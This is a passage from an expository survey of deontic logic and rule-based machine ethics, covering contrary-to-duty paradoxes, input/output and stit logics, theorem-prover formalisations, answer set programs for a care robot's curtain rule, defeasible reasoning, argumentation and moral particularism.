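José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a dyadic logic that allows the step under certain conditions and distinguishes *ideal* from *actual* obligations. Ideally, the system ought neither to disclose the record nor to notify the patient. Once the disclosure is fixed, the system actually ought to notify the patient. The logic avoids both the contradiction and the pragmatic oddity. However, what counts as fixed depends partly on what the agent has decided to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this makes it too easy to escape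 a duty. A person who has decided to break a promise, but could still keep it, would have an actual duty to apologise and only an ideal duty to keep the promise. A data system that had scheduled a disclosure for tonight would be in the same position.

Adding times to the formulas avoids this objection. The system ought to prevent the disclosure until it happens and notify the patient afterwards, so the two duties apply at different times. But some contrary-to-duty obligations apply at the same time as the duty that was violated. A care home might require that there be no camera in the bathroom, and that any camera there have a shutter. If there is a camera, both requirements apply for as long as it is there.

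One could also treat the disclosure as an exception that cancels the original duty, as a defeater does. This removes the conflict, but the disclosure then no longer counts as a violation, so the hospital would have no record that the system broke a rule.

### Norms as inputs and outputs

An instruction such as "notify the patient" is neither true nor false, which makes it awkward material for a logic built on truth. David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre took this seriously in *input/output logic*. They write a norm as a pair (a, b), meaning "if a, then b", and define procedures that take facts as input and give obligations as output. The hospital has three norms:

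- (always, ¬d)
- (¬d, ¬n)
- (d, n)

Suppose the input is d. The simplest procedure collects the conclusion of every norm whose condition follows from the facts. It gives ¬d and n, which is the pragmatic oddity again. A stronger procedure also feeds its outputs back in as inputs. Then ¬d triggers the second norm, and the output contains both n and ¬n. To prevent this, a constrained version sets aside as few norms as needed to make the output compatible with the facts. Here it sets aside the norm against disclosure, leaving n, the advice the operator wanted.

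When input/output logic sets aside a duty that the system has broken, the output no longer includes that duty, so engineers have to record the violation separately. If norms conflict with each other, there may be several ways to choose which ones to set aside, and someone has to decide whether the system should follow one of these choices or do only what all of them require. Input/output logic is also harder to automate with existing provers, because it defines obligations by a procedure instead of by truth in possible worlds. In 2019 Benzmüller and colleagues could report only first experiments with its two simplest procedures.

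### Logics of agency

"The record ought to stay private" does not specify who must keep it private. If a burglar steals the hospital's server, the record is no longer private, but the software may have done everything required of it. Logics of agency make this distinction with an operator meaning "this agent sees to it that", usually shortened to *stit*. Time in these logics branches into possible futures, and an agent's choice rules some of them out. Under Paul Bartha's definition, an agent ought to see to something if it is settled that there will be wrongdoing unless the agent does so. Bartha's versions of Chisholm's sentences are consistent.

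Logics that express obligations as what an agent ought to see to are well suited to requirements that a machine bring something about. They are less suited to requirements that don't mention an agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a car whose doors ought to be closed and whose warning light ought to come on if they are not. One could say that the car ought to see to it that the light comes on, but according to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that a car can have obligations. An engineer might not mind, since a requirement on a warning system need not imply that the system is morally responsible.

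Van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, gave the first complete set of axioms for a stit logic that includes both obligation and explicit time. Such logics can also express whether an agent can do what it ought to do. Van Berkel distinguishes ten meanings of the principle that "ought implies can", so a designer who adopts the principle for a robot with a broken speaker still has to choose among them. The added detail also makes these logics harder to automate. When a student working on the same project as Benzmüller and colleagues automated one temporal stit logic, the programs that search for examples failed because they look for finite models and the logic has only infinite ones.

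A related approach names each action and counts an action as forbidden if performing it leads to a state of violation. John-Jules Meyer published such a logic in 1988, and it avoids Chisholm's contradiction. But in Meyer's logic, once someone has performed a forbidden action, every further action is forbidden too. For example, a system that has disclosed a record when forbidden to do so is then forbidden both to notify the patient and to refrain from notifying them. Albert Anglberger showed in 2008 that adding a counterpart of axiom D lets one prove that no action anyone is able to perform is forbidden.

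### Moral dilemmas and axiom D

Chisholm's hospital faces no real dilemma, since it plainly ought to notify the patient, but other cases are harder. Suppose a care robot has promised to help both Ana and Ben, both have fallen, and it can reach only one of them in time. Let a mean that the robot helps Ana and b that it helps Ben. Its promises give it the duties Oa and Ob. Since it cannot do both, a → ¬b is true in every world under consideration, including the ideal ones. Then Oa gives O¬b by axiom K, and O¬b contradicts Ob by axiom D.

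Some philosophers think that an agent can have two conflicting duties and will do wrong whatever it chooses. Others think that only one of the two is a duty once everything has been considered. Standard deontic logic rules out the first view by assuming, in axiom D, that no action is both obligatory and forbidden. This assumption is older than the logic, since medieval writers already sorted actions into the obligatory, the forbidden and the optional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, given the usual definitions, axiom D is equivalent to the claim that no action falls into two of these classes.

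Deleting D doesn't help much, because a single conflict between obligations still makes everything obligatory. Suppose On and O¬n are both true, and let r be any proposition. The formula n → (¬n → r) is a logical truth, so by necessitation it is obligatory. Applying K twice, first with On and then with O¬n, gives Or.

*Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part I* (Goble, 2003) allows duties to conflict by changing how worlds are ranked. In Goble's weaker logic, P, there may be no best world, and some worlds may not be comparable. The robot can then have a duty to help Ana and a duty to help Ben without having a duty to do everything. But P must drop K, so duties can no longer be added together. If a robot ought to turn off the cooker and ought to call for help, it doesn't follow that it ought to do both.

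Whether a logic should treat conflicting obligations as a contradiction or tolerate them depends on its use. When an engineer is testing a set of rules, a contradiction is useful because it reveals a conflict that the stakeholders need to discuss. In a robot that is already running, such a logic is dangerous because a single conflict would justify any action.

### Trying out logics with one prover

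Building a separate theorem prover for each of the many deontic logics would take a great deal of work. Benzmüller and colleagues avoid this with LogiKEy, a method that translates each logic into *higher-order logic*, for which mature provers already exist. In higher-order logic, one can make general statements about properties and functions as well as about things. LogiKEy mainly uses Isabelle/HOL, in which a person writes a proof and automatic tools fill in steps, look for counterexamples and check whether a set of formulas can be true together.

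The translation makes possible worlds explicit. A formula becomes a property of worlds, the property that a world has when the formula is true there. If Rwv means that world v is ideal from the standpoint of world w, the operator O of standard deontic logic becomes:

Op is true at w exactly when, for every world v, if Rwv then p is true at v.

The engineer obtains axiom D by adding the condition that every world has at least one ideal world, and can switch logics by changing the definition without changing the prover. The translation of system E takes about 30 lines. Benzmüller and colleagues also cite a proof that it is *faithful*, meaning that a formula is valid in system E exactly when its translation is valid in higher-order logic. Without such a proof, a surprising result might come from a faulty translation.

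LogiKEy has three layers. The first contains logics, the second contains moral or legal theories written in them, and the third contains applications, such as a component that checks a smart home's planned actions. A problem in one layer can require engineers to return to a lower one, as in the GDPR example, where the contradiction came from the logic rather than the law. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can answer every question about it. The tools handled the case studies, but these were fairly small.

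The philosopher Alan Gewirth argued that anyone who acts for a purpose must claim a right to freedom and well-being, and must therefore grant the same right to everyone else who acts for purposes. In *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe how they checked this argument in the proof assistant Isabelle. They had to combine Carmo and Jones's logic of obligation with a logic for words such as "I", whose meaning depends on the speaker. The provers helped them find some hidden problems in the argument, and once they had fixed these, the conclusion followed. A sceptic can still reject Gewirth's premises, which the formalisation states exactly.

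### Kant's universal law test as a logic

Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Earlier researchers had formalised parts of Kant's ethics, and in 2022 Lavanya Singh implemented this test in Isabelle using Carmo and Jones's logic. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) turns the test into a new logic, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic (FULL). Its operators for permission and obligation apply to *maxims*, which pair an action with a purpose. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save their life and a murderer who makes the same cut therefore act on different maxims, and only the murderer's is forbidden.

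Philosophers disagree about what it means for a maxim to fail the test. Olson adopts the view that it fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone acted on the maxim. Suppose Karli plans to make a false promise to repay Jan in order to get money for travel. FULL first replaces the names with variables to get the universal law that everyone who wants travel money makes a false promise to somebody. It then adds the assumption that Karli wills both this law and the original maxim. If a contradiction follows, the maxim is impermissible.

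The rules of the logic say nothing about promises or murder. They concern causes and the will, for example that nobody wills both a thing and its opposite, and that whoever wills something also wills what follows from it. Facts about the world have to come from a person. Olson proves three results, on paper and not with a prover:

| Maxim | Facts that a person supplies | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
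| Make a false promise to repay, to get travel money | Someone else wants travel money. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones. | Karli wills that the promise is a way to get money and that it is not. |
| Murder the other candidate, to get a job and keep it | Someone else wants to be hired over Karli. Murder secures the job only if nobody murders the murderer. | Karli wills that the murder secures the job and that it does not. |
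| Never help anyone, to have leisure | Everyone wants leisure. Nobody can live without some help from others. | Karli wills to be alive and not to be alive. |

Olson argues that FULL needs less built-in moral intuition than a list of rules such as "do not lie", and none of the supplied facts is itself a moral judgement. But FULL's verdicts depend heavily on those facts. One of them is that people believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, which is untrue. Combined with the fact that some people do make false promises, it implies that nobody believes any promise to repay. An honest promise then cannot bring in money either, so by the same test it is impermissible too. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse and that the logic's quantifiers, "all" and "some", cannot express this. FULL would need quantifiers such as "few" and "most".

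Olson derives a duty to help somebody from the third result. But because obligations in FULL apply to maxims, the formula literally expresses a duty to help somebody *in order to have leisure*. This is also odd, since Kant would not have admired that motive.

A person also has to write the maxim. Olson points out that the maxim might pass if someone accurately described Karli's murder of Jan as destroying a collection of cells. Choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement, so the procedure still depends on the judgement it was meant to reduce.

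### Varying the logic behind a language model

Language models can now do much of the translation into formulas, and a prover can check the reasoning that follows. Most such systems use a single logic, usually first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some", which has no operator for obligation. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (January 2026) varied the logic and kept the rest of the system as similar as they could. They compared first-order logic, standard deontic logic, system E, and Carmo and Jones's logic, translating all four for Isabelle with the LogiKEy method.

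The researchers wrote or adapted 103 short cases, of which 47 concerned bioethics. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how the premises lead to the conclusion. In one, a patient who is severely confused by a fever refuses a simple treatment that would save their life. The conclusion is that "you" ought to give the treatment, and the explanation is that a refusal made without mental competence is not an autonomous decision. A language model translated each case into formulas, and the theorem prover Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and revised the explanation, up to three times.

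GPT-4o with standard deontic logic performed best, reaching a provable explanation in 77.67% of cases. Standard deontic logic also needed the fewest revisions. First-order logic produced fewer badly formed formulas but validated fewer explanations overall. It did best on common-sense reasoning, while the other three logics did better on permissions and duties, default assumptions and bioethics. This is partly because a first-order system needs an explicit rule that whatever is obligatory is also permitted, whereas in standard deontic logic this follows from axiom D.

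The logic with Chisholm's paradox came first, but the experiment hardly tested the weakness that the dyadic logics were designed to repair, because none of the dataset's categories is devoted to duties that arise from broken duties. The ranking could easily change with a test of such duties, or with current models, which make fewer translation errors than GPT-4o and the early DeepSeek model used in the experiment.

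A successful proof shows only that the conclusion follows from the revised explanation. The revision can add a moral premise, and nobody has to confirm that the premise is true. In the case of the confused patient, only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a valid proof, and it did so after the model added that the duty to provide life-saving treatment takes precedence when a refusal is not autonomous. That may well be right, but it is the point that a doctor and a patient's family might argue about.

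### Is the choice of logic morally neutral?

Farjami and colleagues conclude that the choice of logic is "not a neutral design decision", meaning that it affects how well the system reasons. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, describes a popular view that deontic logic should be neutral in a different sense, namely between moral theories. On this view, moral argument should settle moral questions, and a logic that rules out a serious moral theory is defective even if that theory is false.

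Standard deontic logic rules out some ethical positions. Axiom D excludes moral dilemmas. Necessitation guarantees that something is always obligatory, which contradicts the view that there are no obligations. Less obviously, the theorem O(a ∧ b) → Oa, by which a duty to do two things includes a duty to do the first, also excludes a position. Nair discusses Michael Zimmerman's example of someone invited to a former partner's wedding. The best outcome is that the guest accepts and behaves well, the worst is that the guest accepts and behaves badly, and staying away is in between. A guest who accepted could behave well but would not. *Possibilists* think the guest ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best thing the guest could do. *Actualists* disagree, because accepting would actually lead to the worst outcome. An actualist can agree that the guest ought to accept and behave well,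 yet deny that the guest ought to accept, but the theorem makes that position contradictory.

Suppose a robot in a house with small children ought to fetch medicine from a locked cabinet and lock it again, but a known fault will make it leave the cabinet open. In standard deontic logic, the duty to fetch the medicine and lock the cabinet entails a duty to fetch the medicine. But many people would prefer the robot to leave the cabinet alone until someone repairs the fault.

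One reply is that these systems can be formal theories of obligation rather than logics in the strict sense. Such theories compete with others and must be defended against moral objections. Nair goes further and rejects the demand for neutrality altogether. He argues, but does not claim to have proved, that logic is a very abstract theory of reality and should be judged by all the evidence, including evidence from ethics. On either view, a team that adopts standard deontic logic because a good prover supports it has also adopted some moral claims, which the stakeholders who approved the rules in English have probably never seen. With LogiKEy, the team can run the same rules under several logics and show the stakeholders the cases where the results differ.

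## Exceptions, priorities and competing reasons

Most duties have exceptions, and a robot's duties can conflict. Designers can write every exception into the rule it belongs to, as in the curtain rule, or they can keep the rules short and add a way to decide which one takes priority when they conflict.

### Compiling the curtain rule

Rules with built-in exceptions need no special logic of obligation, according to Troquard and colleagues, who *compile* them into propositional logic by a fixed procedure. Let a mean that the user asks the robot to open the curtains, d that the user is dressed, and h that the user is highly distressed. Three more variables stand for duties: o to open the curtains, n not to open them, and s to say why. The compiled rule is:

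(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

To get there, the procedure turns "φ unless ψ, in which case χ" into (¬ψ → φ) ∧ (ψ → χ). Each exception sits inside the one before it, so the procedure then gathers up the nested conditions, using the fact that p → (q → r) is equivalent to (p ∧ q) → r. For a rule with trigger C₀, normal response O₀, and exceptions C₁ to Cₙ with responses O₁ to Oₙ, the result is:

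- C₀ ∧ … ∧ Cᵢ ∧ ¬Cᵢ₊₁ → Oᵢ, for every i from 0 to n − 1
- C₀ ∧ … ∧ Cₙ → Oₙ

A response is required when its own condition and all earlier ones hold, and the next exception does not. Because each line repeats the earlier conditions, the formula grows with the square of the rule's length. The curtain rule has three conditions in English and eight when compiled, counting repeats. A rule with ten exceptions would go from 11 conditions to 76, which a computer can process easily but a person would find hard to check.

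A solver can now work out the robot's duties when the user asks for the curtains to be opened:

- If the user is dressed and highly distressed, the rule and the facts entail o. They entail neither n nor s, since the rule can be true when both are false.
- If the user is undressed and calm, they entail n and s but not o.
- If the user is undressed and highly distressed, they entail o.

The formula can still be used when a reading is missing. If the user is highly distressed, o follows whether or not they are dressed, so the robot does not need to know. If the user is calm and the robot cannot tell whether they are dressed, the formula implies only that the robot ought either to open the curtains or to refuse and explain.

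Since o and n are separate variables, a solver needs the axiom ¬(o ∧ n) to detect a conflict between them, and even that may not be enough. If the stakeholders add a rule that the robot must not open the curtains after dark, and a dressed user asks at midnight, both o and n follow. But the solver will still find the rules and the axiom consistent, because many other situations satisfy them all. Together, the rules and the axiom entail that a dressed user never asks after dark. To find the conflict, a checking program has to test situations in which both rules apply. If the robot meets such a situation before the conflict is found, its premises contradict each other and entail every duty.

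### How hard the reasoning is

Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of rules entails an obligation is coNP-complete. A "no" is easy to confirm with one situation that satisfies the rules but not the obligation. Confirming a "yes" requires ruling out every such situation, and no known method does this quickly for all rule sets. The proof translates a standard hard problem into a set of rules. Each clause "p or q or r" becomes "if not p then r, unless q", with nothing required when q holds. Even rules with very simple conditions can therefore be hard to reason about together.

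The problem can be solved in polynomial time if every condition is a negated variable and every response is an unnegated one. The curtain rule does not have this form, but an engineer could rewrite it with variables for "has not asked" and "is not highly distressed", and make the duty to explain a separate rule. This method fails if one rule in the set depends on the user being dressed and another on the user being undressed.

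A running robot's task is usually easier than the worst case. If the conditions mention only sensor readings and the robot has every reading, it can substitute the values into the formula to find its duties. The task is harder when readings are missing or when an engineer wants to know what could happen across all situations.

### The rule as an answer set program

*Answer set programming* is a form of logic programming in which a solver computes the sets of conclusions that a list of rules supports. Troquard and colleagues' version of the curtain rule, slightly shortened and with the names spelled out, is:

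```
must_open(C)      :- asks(P,C), dressed(P).
must_open(C)      :- asks(P,C), distressed(P), not dressed(P).
must_not_open(C)  :- asks(P,C), not distressed(P), not dressed(P).
must_explain(P,C) :- must_not_open(C), asks(P,C), not distressed(P), not dressed(P).
```

asks(user,curtains).
distressed(user).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters stand for any person or thing. The last two lines give the facts that the user has asked for the curtains to be opened and is highly distressed. The solver finds one answer set, which contains `must_open(curtains)`.

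Unlike in propositional logic, `not dressed(P)` is true here whenever the program cannot derive `dressed(P)`, so a user counts as undressed if the program has no facts about their clothes. What the robot does when information is missing therefore depends on which condition the programmer names. If the camera fails while a calm user is asking, the robot keeps the curtains closed. If the programmer had instead used a predicate for "undressed" and treated everyone else as dressed, the same failure would make the robot open them.

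Adding facts can also overturn earlier conclusions. If the program contains only the request, it concludes that the robot must refuse, and adding `dressed(user)` reverses this. Such reasoning is called *non-monotonic*, unlike classical logic, where extra premises never remove a conclusion. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, recommend answer set programming for ethics because ethical rules allow exceptions. They cite a program by Jean-Gabriel Ganascia that models three views of lying, including Kant's view and Benjamin Constant's objection to it.

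A program may have several answer sets or none. Two rules are enough to represent the dilemma of the robot that can reach only one of two fallen people:

```
help(ana) :- not help(ben).
help(ben) :- not help(ana).
```

One answer set has the robot help Ana and the other has it help Ben. A programmer can forbid clashing duties in the curtain program by adding the constraint `:- must_open(C), must_not_open(C).`, which rules out any answer set containing both. If the duties do clash, the program then has no answer set. This is safer than a classical contradiction, but it leaves the robot without instructions.

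### The dispute over "unless"

Troquard and colleagues follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in reading "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ → φ. This is equivalent to "φ or ψ", so the order of the parts makes no difference, and "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" means the same as "the user is undressed unless the robot opens the curtains". This odd result causes no problem in the compiled rule, because swapping the parts of "unless ... in which case ..." does change its meaning.

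In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Ziba Assadi and Paola Inverardi, who also worked on the compilation, object to Quine's reading of "unless" as "or". They say it introduces inconsistencies, because p ∨ q ∨ r is not equivalent to (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r). Both formulas are possible readings of "p unless q unless r". If p means that the robot opens the curtains, the first formula lets the robot leave them closed when either exception holds, and the second only when both do. This shows that a chain of bare "unless" clauses is ambiguous, not that Quine's reading is inconsistent. The compiled rule avoids the ambiguity by fixing the nesting and stating what each exception requires.

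Their replacement for "when c₀ then a₀, unless c₁ in which case a₁, unless c₂ ..." is a chain of tests: if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁ then a₁, and so on, ending with "else aₙ". In the original pattern, c₀ is the trigger. Taking the schema literally, with the user's request as c₀, gives these results:

| Situation | Compiled rule | If-then-else schema |
|---|---|---|
| Asked, dressed | Open | Open |
| Asked, undressed, calm | Keep closed and explain | Open |
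| Asked, undressed, highly distressed | Open | Open |
| Not asked, dressed | No duty | Open |
| Not asked, undressed | No duty | Keep closed and explain |

The schema reaches its later branches, which contain the exceptions, only when nobody has asked the robot to open the curtains. The robot then either opens them unprompted or refuses a request that nobody made. Distress has no effect, because the last branch has no condition.

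Assadi and Inverardi's own curtain example works because it departs from the schema. It checks first whether the user is dressed and then whether the user is calm, so each test is for the *absence* of an exception. In their case study, the request comes before the whole chain of tests. When the rule is written this way, the if-then-else form and the compiled formula agree on when to open the curtains, and the dispute over Quine makes no practical difference. The general schema matters more because a program that used it to translate rules automatically would disable their exceptions.

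### Rules that override other rules

A compiled rule is awkward to extend. To add an exception for a dark room into which nobody can see, an engineer has to compile the whole rule again. *Defeasible deontic logic* keeps each exception as a separate rule and ranks the rules:

- r₁: the user asks ⇒ the robot ought to open the curtains
- r₂: the user asks and is undressed ⇒ it ought not to open them
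- r₃: the user asks, is undressed and is highly distressed ⇒ it ought to open them
- r₂ outranks r₁, and r₃ outranks r₂

The arrow ⇒ means "normally". A duty follows if at least one applicable rule supports it and each applicable rule for the opposite duty ranks below one of these supporting rules. Covering the dark room case requires only a fourth rule and a statement that it outranks r₂. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (2012) cites a proof that propositional defeasible logic has linear complexity, so reasoning time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule set.

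In this example, the more specific rule always wins, and it is tempting to have a program rank all rules by how specific they are. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) explains why this goes wrong for duties. Suppose the care home that bans bathroom cameras adds a rule about falls, so that it now has three:

- There ought to be no camera in a bathroom.
- If a resident often falls in the bathroom, there ought to be a camera in it.
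- If there is a camera in a bathroom, it ought to be one with a shutter.

The rules about falls and shutters are both more specific than the ban, and both conflict with it, since the ban also covers cameras with shutters. The rule about falls is an exception, so the home does nothing wrong by installing a camera for that resident. The shutter rule only limits the damage after someone has broken the ban. A program that ranks rules by specificity would treat the two alike and stop counting an unauthorised camera as a violation. People therefore have to tell the program which rules are exceptions and which are contrary-to-duty obligations, or the logic has to represent the difference. Logicians are still working on the second approach, and *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) is a recent attempt to give conditional duties with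 exceptions a precise meaning.

It also matters whether an overridden duty no longer exists or is only outweighed. W. D. Ross used the term *prima facie* for duties that are only outweighed. If a robot stops fetching someone's tea to answer an alarm that turns out to be false, the duty to fetch the tea should return. Logicians call this *reinstatement*. The defeasible obligations in *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* are not reinstated.

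### Reasons as defaults

Many philosophers think of a duty as the outcome of weighing reasons. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, give the example of someone who has promised to meet Emma for lunch and, on the way, sees a friend, Max, drowning in a canal. The reason to rescue Max is weightier, so the person ought to rescue him. But a reason can also lose its force without being outweighed. Suppose Eric says that Tweety is a bird, and Rachael says that Eric can't tell birds from other things. Rachael has given no reason to think that Tweety isn't a bird, but Eric's statement is no longer much of a reason to think that it is. The philosopher John Pollock called this *undercutting* a reason, as opposed to *rebutting* it with a stronger reason for the opposite conclusion.

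John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) builds on default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, to represent both kinds of defeat. A *default* is a rule whose premise is a reason for its conclusion. A default is triggered when its premise holds. It then counts towards the result unless a stronger triggered default favours a conflicting conclusion, or another default removes it from consideration. What the agent ought to do follows from the facts and the conclusions of the remaining defaults.

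Consider a care robot whose patient is at high risk without a medicine but refuses to take it. Two defaults apply:

- δ₁: the patient refuses → do not give the medicine (autonomy)
- δ₂: the risk is high → give the medicine (beneficence)

If neither default outranks the other, the theory allows two coherent outcomes, one that follows δ₁ and one that follows δ₂, and so represents the conflict as a dilemma. If the hospital ranks autonomy higher, δ₁ overrides δ₂ and the robot ought to withhold the medicine.

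Now suppose a fever has left the patient severely confused. The hospital could add a third default, under which severe confusion removes δ₁ from consideration. The refusal is then no longer a reason to withhold the medicine, so the robot ought to give it, even though δ₁ still outranks δ₂. The hospital gets the right result for confused patients without ranking autonomy lower for everyone else. GRACE, an architecture for controlling AI agents, uses reasons of this kind while a system runs.

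The surviving defaults can also produce duties that don't appear in any single rule. In another of Nair and Horty's examples, someone with $15 has promised $5 to a friend and $5 to charity, and a film costs $7. The person ought not to see the film, though neither promise is about films. Some philosophers infer a separate reason against seeing it, derived from the reasons to keep the two promises. Horty thinks this extra reason is unnecessary because the conclusion follows directly from the promises and the arithmetic.

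### Arguments, values and weights

Formal argumentation represents the same conflict as a graph. Phan Minh Dung's *abstract argumentation* records only which arguments attack which others, not their content. A set of arguments is *stable* if its members do not attack each other and they attack every argument outside the set. In the patient's case, the argument from refusal and the argument from risk attack each other, so each forms a stable set by itself.

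Trevor Bench-Capon's *value-based argumentation* labels arguments with the values they promote, and *audiences* rank those values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. A patients' rights group that puts autonomy first would keep the argument from refusal, while a doctor who puts well-being first would keep the argument from risk, and neither would be making a logical mistake. Morgan and Wyner's *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* surveys 57 articles on such methods and reports two difficulties relevant to the patient example. First, not every argument promotes a value; "the patient is too confused to refuse" is most naturally an attack on another argument. Second, deciding whether some ranking of the values would make an argument acceptable is NP-hard, even in quite restricted graphs.

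Weighted argumentation uses numbers instead of rankings. In *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025) apply it to a patient who refuses medicine. They treat "respect autonomy" and "act beneficently" as assumptions that an argument can defeat. They deliberately give weights only to facts, with 9 for the patient's strong refusal and 7 for the risk of harm. An argument is as strong as the weakest weighted fact it uses, so the argument against giving the medicine has a strength of 9 and the argument for giving it has a strength of 7.

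At first the program finds the same two solutions as Horty's theory, one for each principle. The user can set an *inconsistency budget*, which allows the program to ignore attacks up to a given weight. With a budget of 7, the program finds a third solution, in which the robot respects both principles and so should both give and withhold the medicine. The robot cannot do both, but the solution lets the user compare the weights of the two actions. Baldi and colleagues interpret the result as a slight recommendation not to give the medicine, which a human operator may override.

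The recommendation depends on a comparison that is hard to justify. Subtracting a 7 for risk from a 9 for reluctance makes sense only if the two scales measure the same thing, and treating them as equal gives the principles equal weight after all. The recommendation is also sensitive to the risk estimate. Baldi and colleagues assume a risk of 0.7 for a patient with a severity of 0.9 and reduced mental capacity rated 0.8, but earlier in the same work they give a patient with the same two ratings a risk of 95%. With that figure, giving the medicine would win by 9.5 to 9.

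The patient's reduced mental capacity raises the estimated risk but does not change the weight given to the refusal. In Horty's theory, a designer could instead use the reduced capacity to undercut the refusal. This is probably closer to how a doctor would think, because a confused patient's refusal may not express what the patient wants, whatever the risk.

### Where priorities and weights come from

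None of these methods supplies its own priorities. Townsend and colleagues leave them to the stakeholders. Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil use the ranking of values that prevails in a society, which works less well where the society is divided. Users can also provide the priorities. In another example from Troquard and colleagues, people wait their turn at a public office. Ana, who has number 3, has agreed to let blind people go first, and Luc, who is blind and has number 5, has agreed to accept such offers. The program calls Luc on turn 3 and thanks Ana. The exception exists only because both of them chose it, so nobody had to rank disability against order of arrival for the whole queue.

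Priorities can depend on circumstances too. In Horty's theory, they can themselves be conclusions of defaults, so a hospital could have one default that ranks autonomy first on ordinary wards and another that ranks survival first in the emergency department. These two defaults can conflict when an ordinary ward has an emergency, so the hospital may also need to say which one wins. According to Morgan and Wyner, most systems take a fixed order of values as given, and whether that order should change with the situation is an unsolved problem in the field. They add that personal preferences should not always decide, since complying with a norm may matter more.

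A ranking compares rules one at a time, so it does not determine whether two weaker reasons can together outweigh a stronger one. Nair and Horty count this among the questions that existing theories have not answered adequately. They also point out that a reasoner should establish what it can do before deciding what it ought to do. If the robot is unsure whether it can help both Ana and Ben but decides what it ought to do first, it might conclude that it ought to help both and infer, because "ought" implies "can", that it is able to.

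### Rules learned from judged cases

Designers who cannot state their priorities may still be able to judge cases, and a program can look for rules that fit their judgements. *Inductive logic programming* does this by learning logical rules rather than statistical patterns. Given background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, it searches for a hypothesis H such that B and H together entail the positive examples but not the negative ones.

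Michael and Susan Anderson built several systems that learn from pairs of actions. MedEthEx gives advice on medical dilemmas, and EthEl helps decide how to remind an elderly patient about medicine. Both use scores for each duty to learn when one action *supersedes* another, meaning that it is ethically preferable. A later system, GenEth, applies the approach to other domains. The Andersons thus obtain priorities from ethicists' verdicts instead of asking for numbers directly.

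Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi give a small example of this process in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*. A customer asks about a product, and an employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to the question. A trainer judges this answer and two similar ones unethical, and two others acceptable. The learning program, XHAIL, first lists the verdicts to be explained. It then builds a detailed rule for each, using every relevant fact it has about the answer, and replaces the particular answers with variables. Finally, it deletes unnecessary conditions. In less than two seconds, it produces the rule that an answer is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan and irrelevant to the question.

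A manager can read this rule and object to it, which is much harder with a neural network. But five cases are too few to distinguish it from the shorter rule "an answer is unethical if it is a sensitive slogan". All three unethical answers are irrelevant slogans, and the two acceptable ones are neither irrelevant nor slogans, so both rules fit equally well. XHAIL is supposed to prefer shorter rules, and under the shorter one an employee could not mention the environment even to a customer who had asked about it. A sixth case, in which the trainer approved a relevant slogan, would rule out the shorter rule, but somebody has to realise that this case is missing.

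### Can anyone list the exceptions?

*Moral particularists* doubt that any list of rules could be adequate. They start from *holism*, the view that a feature can count in favour of an action in one situation but count against it, or not at all, in another. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, divides their position into two claims. The first is that no finite account can specify when a feature provides a reason, and the second is that no finite account can specify how reasons combine to determine what to do. For an engineer, the first claim means that a rule's list of exceptions is never complete, and the second means that no table of priorities or weights will always give the right answer.

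Horty replies that holism does not lead to particularism. The defaults for the patient already behave as holists say reasons do, since a refusal counts against giving the medicine when the patient is lucid but has no weight when the patient is severely confused. Three general rules produce this difference, so a reason can depend on its context even if the rules that govern it are finite in number and the same in every case.

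Particularists can answer that this is only a small model, and that real life always includes another circumstance that the rules omit. But Berker argues that if neither claim allows a finite account, particularists no longer have a coherent notion of a reason. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge worry in *Turning on Default Reasons* (2007) that, on a radical holist view, an enormous range of considerations could be reasons. Some philosophers have suggested that particularists should accept *default reasons*, features that count in a particular way unless something interferes. Väyrynen's *Particularism and Default Reasons* (2004) examines whether they can do so consistently. A few features also seem to count the same way everywhere. For example, it is hard to think of a case in which the suffering that an action causes an animal is no reason against it.

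Engineers do not need a complete theory of morality for a dressing robot, because it does only a few things in one kind of place. But even if a finite set of rules would be enough, the stakeholders may not have found it. In an unforeseen case, a set of defaults gives the normal answer because no rule marks the case as an exception. Suppose a user who is dressed and calm asks for the curtains to be opened while a violent former partner, whom the user has not seen, is standing in the garden. A carer who noticed the former partner would leave the curtains closed. The robot would open them, even if its camera had a clear view of the garden, unless someone had already written a rule for that case.

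## Representing actions, causes and consequences

The robot that opens the curtains while a violent former partner stands in the garden might do better with a broader rule, such as "never put the user in serious danger". The robot can detect a request and respond to it, but the danger here would be a result of opening the curtains. To follow this rule, the robot therefore needs a model of what its actions cause.

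Some requirements also depend on how a harm comes about. Many people think that a doctor may give a dying patient a painkiller that could shorten the patient's life, but may not end the pain by killing the patient. Death is a side effect in the first case and the means of ending the pain in the second. The *doctrine of double effect*, which comes from Catholic theology, allows some harms as side effects that it would forbid as means. A rule of the form "when this happens, do that" cannot express this difference.

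### Causal agency models

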